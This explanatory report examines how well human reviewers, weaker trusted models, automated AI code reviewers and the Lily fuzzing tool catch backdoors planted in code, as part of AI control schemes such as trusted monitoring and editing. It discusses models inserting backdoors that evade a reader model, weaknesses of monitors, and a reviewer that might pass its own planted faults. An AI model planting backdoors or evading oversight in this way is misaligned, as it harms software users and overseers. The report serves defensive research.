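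The effect may be so large partly because reviewers do not usually think about security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 developers. When asked what kinds of problem they look for in a review, only 9 mentioned security, but once the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. A user can tell a trusted model to look for backdoors every time, so the fairer comparison is with the reviewers who had the instruction. More than half of those reviewers still missed the first vulnerability.

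Some people cannot find a fault even when they know that there is one. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which 146 people reviewed about 140 lines of code with one vulnerability. The researchers then told them that the code was vulnerable, without naming the type of vulnerability, and let them look again. The warning helped many of those who had missed the vulnerability, but 60 people, or 41 percent, still did not find it. A trusted model that has to edit a flagged program is in a similar position.

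These rates may not carry over to backdoors in APPS programs. A typical APPS solution has 18 lines, which should make it easier to read. But the researchers chose common vulnerabilities that an attentive reviewer could find, while a model planting a backdoor would try to choose one that reviewers would miss. Both experiments measured only whether reviewers found the vulnerabilities, so they do not show how often the same people would object to sound code.

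### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested language models as readers of programs. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code. Its critiques are lists of comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the program.

OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that the location of each fault was known. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then compared several critiques of the same program, without knowing the source of each, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug.

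The contractors also had to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this condition, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Many bugs that a model usually catches can still meet it. If a critic catches a bug 80 percent of the time, the chance that it misses the bug at least once in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

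For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the human reviewers wrote fewer comments, and they accept that some people could probably outperform the models.

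CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a person had already noticed. Raters preferred its critiques of these mistakes to human ones 63 percent of the time. The mistakes were easier for people to spot, which probably explains part of the difference. Another part may come from CriticGPT's training, which used mostly inserted bugs and taught it to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. The results on inserted bugs might therefore overstate how often CriticGPT would catch a backdoor of a kind that the contractors seldom thought of.

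Training a model specifically to find faults still helps a lot. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without this training would need about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to miss as few inserted bugs. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that a user could make a weak trusted model much better at finding faults without making it better at everything else.

### Real bugs and invented ones

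A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that do not exist. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT did, but many more than the human reviewers. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λn

where *r* is another model's prediction of how highly people would rate the critique, *n* is the number of passages it comments on, and *λ* is a number that the researchers set. Suppose a critique with two comments has a rating of 1.0 and one with five comments has a rating of 0.5. With *λ* at 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 1.0. With *λ* at 0.2, the long one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Raising *λ* has much the same effect as lowering a suspicion threshold, since it catches more faults and raises more false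 alarms. By trying several values, the researchers traced a Pareto frontier between complete critiques and accurate ones.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that people working with CriticGPT did better than that frontier. They wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and invented fewer problems than the model alone. When OpenAI later trained a code reviewer for daily use, it considered avoiding false alarms more important for usability than catching every bug.

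At its usual setting, CriticGPT commented on an average of four passages per program, so replacing every program that received a comment would probably mean replacing almost all of them. The APPS scheme needs a single score for each program. McAleese and colleagues tested something similar by training models on pairs of good and bad programs to estimate the probability that a program was good. Small models struggled to tell code with an inserted bug from code without one, and larger models did better. A scheme that relies on a weaker model's scores may therefore miss inserted bugs.

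Critiques could find bugs that these scores missed. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest scoring model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time. It may therefore be better to have the trusted model write out its objections, then score how serious they are. But the 54 percent doesn't account for false alarms, so scores made this way might not rank programs better.

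On hard contest problems, critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly improve contractors' ability to pick the correct solution from a pair. McAleese and colleagues took the problems from a set similar to CodeContests and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes per pair and could not run the code. The faults were unintentional, and for some problems the researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to find one correct solution. A reader that could not have solved a problem may be unable to tell whether a solution works.

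### A game between authors and readers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, came closer to the APPS scheme by having language models plant the faults as well as look for them. They took 225 competition-level programs from APPS and made a game of it, with a design based on the 2023 experiments. One model, the author, receives a problem with a correct solution, adds a backdoor to the solution and names an input that triggers it. Another model, the reader, says whether the program has a backdoor. The author wins if three things are true:

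1. The program still passes the original tests.
2. It gives a wrong output on the trigger input.
3. The reader does not flag it.

The author has up to five attempts to meet the first two conditions. If every attempt fails, the reader wins by default. Otherwise the researchers remove all comments from the program, ask the reader for five separate judgements and take the majority verdict. Voting helps a fairly good reader but hurts a poor one. If the judgements were independent, it would raise a 60 percent chance of flagging a given backdoor to 68 percent, and lower a 40 percent chance to 32 percent.

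Fourteen models played both roles. Engels and colleagues converted their win rates into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. If *A* is the author's rating and *R* is the reader's, then:

probability that the reader wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − R)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50 percent chance. If the author's rating is 400 points higher, the reader wins about 9 percent of the time. A reader that beats an author three times out of four should have a rating 191 points higher than the author's. Each model receives two ratings, one as an author and one as a reader. A computer finds the ratings that best fit the results of all 196 pairings between the 14 authors and 14 readers.

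Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They acknowledge that this is an imperfect measure of ability, because people may vote for a pleasant style. Models with higher general ratings had much higher ratings as authors but only slightly higher ratings as readers.

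Planting a successful backdoor was still difficult. Even the strongest authors did not significantly exceed a 50 percent success rate against the weakest readers. The line for readers is nearly flat, so a somewhat stronger trusted model would not read much better than a weak one. This is encouraging for a user who has only a weak trusted model, but it also means that a user cannot expect to keep up with stronger authors just by upgrading the reader.

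### How 50 percent and 10 percent can both hold

In the same paper, the estimated chance of successful oversight in the backdoor game is only 10.0 percent when the strong model's general rating is 400 points above the trusted model's. This is much lower than the 50 percent result, which comes from games the models actually played. The 14 models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so Engels and colleagues got the 10.0 percent estimate by extending the fitted lines and assuming that they stay straight.

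The 10.0 percent also refers to a chain of supervision. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next, up to the strongest. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps with a 70 percent chance each give 49 percent. Engels and colleagues used whichever number of steps gave the best result. Their options included a single step, so one reader checking the strong author directly would have at most a 10.0 percent chance under the same assumptions.

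A steep line for authors is enough to connect the two figures. Suppose the strongest author and the weakest reader are evenly matched in the game. An author with a general rating 400 points above that reader's would be 126 points stronger than any author tested. If each of those points added three points to the author's game rating, its lead over the reader would be 378 points, and the reader would win about 10 percent of the time. The factor of three is chosen here to make the figures meet, and the published line may have a different slope. (The closeness of 10.0 percent to the 9 percent that the Elo formula gives for a 400-point lead is a coincidence. For a game in which models debate a question before a judge, the same general gap gives 51.7 percent.)

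Whether the lines would stay straight is doubtful, because of what made the stronger authors win. Stronger models were better at producing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the reader. Let *v* be the probability that an author produces a working backdoor and *d* the probability that the reader detects one that works. The reader then wins with probability:

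W = 1 − v(1 − d)

If *v* is 60 percent and *d* is 30 percent, the reader wins 58 percent of the games, although it misses most of the working backdoors. Once *v* reaches 100 percent, the reader's success rate levels off at *d*, here 30 percent. It could fall to 10 percent only if the reader missed nine out of ten working backdoors. The prediction of 10.0 percent is therefore probably too pessimistic if stronger authors hide their backdoors no better than weaker ones. However, the strongest author in the experiment was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and much stronger models may hide backdoors better.

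The formula also shows that the reader's 50 percent win rate can differ from the detection rate, *d*. If the reader wins half the games, *v*(1 − *d*) is 50 percent. The detection rate is then 50 percent if the author always produces a working backdoor, but only about 17 percent if the author does so 60 percent of the time. In the APPS scheme, only working backdoors need to be detected, so *d* is the figure that matters for safety.

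### What the win rates leave out

The game has no penalty for false alarms. A reader that flagged every program would win every time, but a user who relied on it would replace every program. Two readers that each flag 60 percent of working backdoors would have the same win rate against the same author, even if one also flagged 10 percent of sound programs and the other flagged 50 percent. The first would be as good as the suspicion score in the invented example, while the second would be little better than choosing programs at random. To tell them apart, an experimenter would also have to test them on sound APPS programs, preferably including difficult ones that a weak model cannot follow.

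The win rates are also averages, which can be far from the worst case. All but three of the readers missed one backdoor written by GPT-4o.

In other respects the game may have been too easy for the readers. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors had to get past only automated tests and a model, and were often obvious to humans. The backdoors were also written by ordinary models that had been instructed to plant them but had no training in deception. A user with time to read the flagged programs, or a random sample of the others, might therefore catch many backdoors of this kind that a weak model misses. Human review may be less reliable for subtler faults, since many reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues missed well-known vulnerabilities they had been asked to look for.

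## Checking AI-written code in working repositories, 2025–2026

The programs in the experiments above stand alone, but in working software a language model mostly changes existing code. Developers keep this code in a repository, which also stores its history, and propose each change as a pull request. Other people or programs review the request, and if they approve it, the developer merges the change into the shared code.

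Working repositories lack most of the features that made APPS convenient. Someone reviewing a change needs to know more than its text shows, and a replacement is harder to write than an 18-line APPS exercise.

### More changes than reviewers can read

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's production code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The 80 percent figure is probably a slight underestimate, because other software generated some of the remaining lines automatically. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck.

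An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change at Anthropic. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website, claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate with this figure.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the load on reviewers at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of new pull requests as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull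 requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company coped mainly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If 11 percent of the earlier pull requests had no human review, and 32 percent of a total 3.1 times as large had none, the number without human review rose about ninefold.

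He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, did not become a larger share of the total. After merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. These findings are mildly reassuring about honest mistakes, though He and colleagues note that such measures miss many defects. They provide no evidence about planted faults, because developers revert only what they have noticed and have no reason to look for a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

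The shortage of reviewers also affects the choice of a suspicion threshold. Suppose the company had sent the most suspicious 10 percent of pull requests to people for careful review. With 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers, it would have to cut that share to about 5 percent to keep each reviewer's load the same. The company is unusually committed to AI tools, so other companies may have seen smaller increases.

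### When a comment is worth making

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its family of coding models. Unlike CriticGPT, which read single programs, this reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines, and further training for review improved it again.

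The reviewer should make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. C_saved is the harm that a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage that a wrong one does. A comment is worth making if the total is above zero, which is the case when

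P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

For example, suppose that checking a comment takes half an hour and that a wrong comment does harm equivalent to losing another hour. A comment is then worth making if it is at least 14 percent likely to be right about a bug that would waste ten hours, or at least 75 percent likely to be right about a bug that would waste one hour. Checking can take considerable time. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described comments on her own code that she at first thought were wrong and realized were right only after an hour of close study.

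OpenAI chose precision over recall. Precision is the share of comments that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then protects nobody. This choice is sensible for everyday bugs, but the same formula gives a different result for backdoors. If a backdoor would do as much harm as 1,000 lost hours, a warning is worth making even when it has only a 0.15 percent chance of being right. A reviewer tuned for everyday use may therefore withhold many warnings that a user worried about backdoors would want.

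### One model as author and reviewer

The reviewer comments on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Developers change the code after 46 percent of these comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written pull requests. These are OpenAI's figures for its own product. The change rates are also only a rough guide to whether the comments were right, since a developer may ignore a good comment or follow a bad one.

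If a company replaced every Codex pull request that received a comment, it would discard more than a third of the model's work. More than half of the comments would be ones that the author had not thought worth changing the code for. The figures also leave out faults in the other 64 percent of pull requests, where the reviewer made no comment.

Trębacz and colleagues tested how much computing the reviewer needs by giving it smaller and smaller reasoning budgets to find faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computing needed to write the code, it found a large share of the serious faults, which supports the idea that checking code can take less computing than writing it. As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, but the faults in the two sets may have differed in difficulty. A similar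 reviewer had also already caught all of these faults, so the test does not show how many the reviewer would miss in new code.

Unlike the trusted model in the APPS scheme, the reviewer here is the same model as the author, Codex. The reviewer improves whenever the author does, so it need not fall behind in skill. But if Codex would plant a fault as the author, it might also let that fault pass as the reviewer. A weaker trusted model avoids this problem if it has no harmful intent, as the scheme assumes, but it may not understand the code it reads.

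OpenAI monitors the risk by comparing the reviewer's results on code from Codex and from people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, but the difference between 46 and 53 percent is hard to interpret. Codex might make fewer mistakes worth fixing, the reviewer might understand Codex's mistakes less well, or developers might take less care over code they did not write. None of these explanations involves a deliberate fault, and the results of comparing ordinary comments would barely change if the reviewer let a few faults through.

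Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled, while reviews with a comment stayed at about three a month. Some reviewers may have relied on the automated review when they approved code without commenting. If so, the human and automated checks were less independent than they appeared.

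### Comparing a program before and after a change

Unlike a single APPS program, a repository provides an earlier version of the same software as evidence. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by comparing how a program behaves before and after a change. Lily does not depend on a language model's opinion of the code.

Kokkonis and colleagues cite several attacks on open-source software. In 2024, attackers put a backdoor into the repository of XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools that thousands of projects include. The backdoor took effect only when OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, used the XZ Utils code. It weakened the login check, which made unauthorised access possible. People discovered it because of anomalies in performance. In a large system, a fault can cause harm far from where it is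 in the code. Someone who reviewed only OpenSSH's own code would have found nothing wrong, because the backdoor was in software that OpenSSH depended on.

Lily relies on fuzzing, a method of testing that runs a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer makes small random changes to existing inputs and keeps any that reach a new part of the code. Lily also records system calls, which are the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. It checks a change as follows:

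1. Lily runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier checks. For each input it notes which types of system call occur, and it treats these combinations as normal.
2. The fuzzer generates new inputs for the new version, usually for ten minutes.
3. If an input produces a combination that is not among the normal ones, Lily runs the same input on the old version.
4. If the old version does not produce that combination either, Lily raises an alarm and lists the changed lines that seem responsible.

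One of the test cases was a real backdoor in vsFTPd, a file-transfer program. Anyone who entered a username containing the characters ":)" could get full control of the computer. When the fuzzer tries such a name, the new version opens a network connection and starts a command program, a combination that does not occur in normal use. The previous version does neither with the same name. The two releases differ by 1,407 lines, and Lily's report narrows these down to seven.

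Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs. Because fuzzing is partly random, they ran it 20 times on each change and counted the runs that raised an alarm. A release can contain years of commits, each of which is a single recorded change.

| Type of change | Backdoored changes | Runs that detected the backdoor | Sound changes | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 13 | 90% | 432 | 0.2% |
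| Releases | 50 | 83% | 50 | 4.3% |

Lily's false-alarm rates are low because it flags only behaviour that differs from the new version's normal behaviour and that the old version did not show. The first condition alone raised alarms on 14 percent of the runs on sound commits, and the second alone on 10 percent. Requiring both brought the rate down to 0.2 percent.

Results varied widely between programs. Lily detected the backdoor in every run on the releases of seven programs, but in only 39 percent of runs for the image library libpng, partly because the older releases were poorly set up for fuzzing. Of the 43 false alarms on clean releases, 40 came from two releases of one audio library. Each of the two raised a false alarm in all 20 of its runs, so running the tool again would not have cleared them.

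Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent produces many false alarms for each real one if backdoors are rare. Suppose one commit in 10,000 has a backdoor. Among a million commits, Lily would catch about 90 of the 100 backdoors and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real. This could still be practical, because people would have to check only about one commit in 500.

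The large number of runs makes the detection rates look more certain than they are, because the 50 backdoored releases reuse the same 13 backdoors as the commits. Three of these reproduce real attacks, ten are synthetic, and all come from a collection that Kokkonis and colleagues had built themselves. XZ Utils is not among the 13 programs, so the results do not show whether Lily would have caught its backdoor. The fuzzer can also reveal a fault only if it reaches the faulty code, and in a wider sample of code changes it reached about 32 percent of the lines on average.

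Lily also has a narrower purpose than the APPS scheme. Kokkonis and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden function that gives somebody extra privileges or access. Lily does not look for faults that give nobody access, such as a program printing a wrong total for certain strings. For the faults it does cover, its score is based on observed behaviour, which makes it more like runtime assurance tools than a reader's impression of the code.

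When Lily raises an alarm, the developers can reject the change and keep the version they already have, as in the old proposal for flight software to use an earlier release as the backup. If the old version is sound, rejection is safe and the software keeps working, but the developers lose the intended improvement or repair unless someone else does the work.

### The cost of replacement on long tasks

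Whether a weaker model can do that work depends on the size of the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tests a model on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

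In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two models compared earlier on APPS. METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, so the January values are approximate.

METR has not tested what happens when one model takes over another's task, so the cost of replacement has to be inferred. Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. A model with a horizon of *h* then completes a task of length *t* with probability

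p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

The table applies this to a task that would take a person four hours, using METR's time horizons from January. The last column shows how much usefulness a user would lose by replacing Claude Opus 4.5's work with each weaker model's.

| Model | Time horizon | Chance of completing a four-hour task | Loss from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1% | 56 points |
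| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 20% | 37 points |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 47% | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 57% | None |

On the APPS exercises in 2023, the corresponding loss was about 15 points. With GPT-4 as the fallback on four-hour tasks, replacement would almost amount to discarding the work. If one backdoor does as much harm as ten lost tasks, replacing a change is worthwhile only when the chance of a backdoor is above 5.6 percent, compared with 1.5 percent on the APPS exercises. In software that many people depend on, a backdoor could do far more harm than that, so replacement might be justified at a much lower probability.

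The exact losses are uncertain. METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, which would put the loss with GPT-4 between 40 and 74 points. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The assumption about the odds is doubtful too. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. If GPT-4 did as well on half-hour tasks as on 3.5-minute tasks, its chance of success on a four-hour task would be about 11 percent, and the loss would be 46 points, still most of the stronger model's success rate.

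Fithian's result also affects the choice of a trusted model. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a half-hour horizon may therefore be only slightly more capable than one with a three-minute horizon, and still far less capable than one with a five-hour horizon.

Time horizons probably overstate what strong models achieve in ordinary work, and so the number of points that a user can lose. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that models can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно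 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI on its own research tasks:

| Time a person would need | Completed by agents alone in March 2026 | Latest figure, reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If OpenAI used its March agents as the fallback for the newer ones, it would lose 22 or 23 points. That is fewer points than in most of the calculations above, but it is at least half of the tasks the newer agents complete. The comparison is rough because OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. It still suggests that falling back on a model only months older can lose a large share of the work, and a user who wants a model weak enough to trust may have to choose an even older one.

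The gap may keep growing if the trusted model stays the same. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November 2026 update put the time horizon of recent models at about a work week, and that it doubles every 3.6 months. A person could take over instead of a weak model, but redoing 5 out of every 100 four-hour tasks would take that person 20 hours.

Dividing the work into short pieces only partly solves the problem, because some tasks are hard to split into independent parts. METR chooses tasks of this kind, such as debugging a system where each repair reveals a new problem. However, the suspicious part of a long task may be small. In the study by He and colleagues, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines. A model that could not have done the whole task might still be able to rewrite a change of that size, if the rest of the work is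 sound and shows what the missing part should do.

### Whether editing avoids the cost

Trusted editing applies the same idea on a smaller scale. If the trusted model removes seven suspicious lines and keeps the rest of the code from a four-hour task, the length of the task matters much less. In the vsFTPd case, the added lines do nothing except open the connection and start the command program, so an editor that has Lily's report only needs to delete them and the code that calls them.

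Lily reports an input that triggers the suspicious behaviour and the lines that seem responsible. Editors lacked this help for APPS programs that passed all their tests. In the tests on backdoored releases, Lily's reports averaged 12 lines or fewer for every program, although some releases differed by about two million lines. After an edit, the developers can rerun the input to see whether the behaviour has gone. This would not prove that the edit removed the whole fault, but it is a better check than a test that the program already passed before the edit.

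The advantage disappears when nobody has located the fault. OpenAI's experiment with smaller budgets suggests that checking code may take less skill than writing it, but that experiment used a strong reviewer. A model with a time horizon of a few minutes might not be able to follow code that would have taken a person hours to write.

Needless edits are also riskier in a large codebase, because they can break distant code that the existing tests may not cover. An editor that acted on every comment from OpenAI's reviewer would often alter code that its author saw no reason to change.

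Authors often use Codex to make the changes that OpenAI's reviewer prompts, which is some evidence that comments lead to repairs. But in these cases the strong model repairs its own code, so if it had planted the fault, the user would be relying on it to remove the fault honestly. Trusted editing requires the weaker model to write the repair, and neither OpenAI's figures nor the tests of Lily measure how often a weaker model could do so in a large repository.
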